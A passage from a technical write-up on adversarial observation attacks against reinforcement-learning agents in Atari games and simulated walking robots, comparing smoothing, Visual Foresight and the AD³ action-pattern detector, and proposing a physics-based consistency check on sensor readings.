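|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | none | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| | 0.01 | −19.8 | 21.0 | 0.4 |
| | 0.02 | −20.0 | −20.6 | 5.3 |
| | 0.05 | −20.0 | −20.6 | −14.1 |
| Freeway | none | 34.0 | 30.0 | 32.0 |
| | 0.01 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| | 0.02 | 0.8 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| | 0.05 | 2.2 | 21.1 | 23.9 |

In Pong, smoothing gave complete protection at ε = 0.01 and none at ε = 0.02. The agents had trained with a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004, so they withstood perturbations two and a half times that size but not five times. Tekgul and colleagues report that training with a larger ε led to poor performance. In Freeway, the smoothed agent scored about 21 under all five attacks at ε = 0.05, perhaps because it had settled into one fixed behaviour whatever it saw.

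Visual Foresight restored the full score in Pong against FGSM at every budget but not against the universal perturbation. One possible reason is that a fixed pattern also appears in earlier frames, so a prediction made from them may contain it too. If so, constant sensor errors would cause the same problem for any defence that compares each reading with recent ones.

The equivalent test on a walking robot would take little work, since Zhang and colleagues published trained agents with their 2020 paper. An experimenter could compute a fixed vector separately for an ordinary agent and a smoothed one, with ε from 0.05 to 0.2, and compare the agents' returns under these vectors and under fixed random vectors as a control.

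### Detecting a fixed perturbation

Tekgul and colleagues also built a detector, AD³, that monitors the agent's actions rather than its observations. It records how often each action follows another in 12 normal episodes, then uses 24 more to set a threshold for how far normal episodes stray from that pattern. It raises an alarm if the KL divergence between the current pattern and the recorded one stays above the threshold. AD³ caught every attack in Pong without a false alarm. In Freeway it was perfect in 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack. It was less reliable in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had collected enough actions.

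The evaluation of AD³ covered only games with a short list of actions, and two features would make the detector hard to use on a walking robot. First, it relies on a table of action pairs, which needs actions that recur, but torques vary continuously. Sorting each of Walker2d's six torques into five ranges would give 15,625 possible actions and about 244 million pairs. Second, detection in Pong and Freeway began only after the first 200 to 400 steps of each game, while a Hopper agent under a strong attack can fall within 80 steps.

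The controller could also use physics to check its readings. Eight of Walker2d's nine velocity readings have a matching position reading, and each velocity must agree with how the position changes over time. In the earlier invented example, a normalised offset of 0.05 adds 0.15 radians per second to the knee's speed reading. Over an eight-second episode, the speed readings would then imply 1.2 radians more rotation than the angle readings show. Averaging the mismatch would reveal the offset, and the controller could subtract it. The check would miss constant errors in the eight positions and in the forward speed, so an attacker who knew about it could still perturb nine of the 17 readings.
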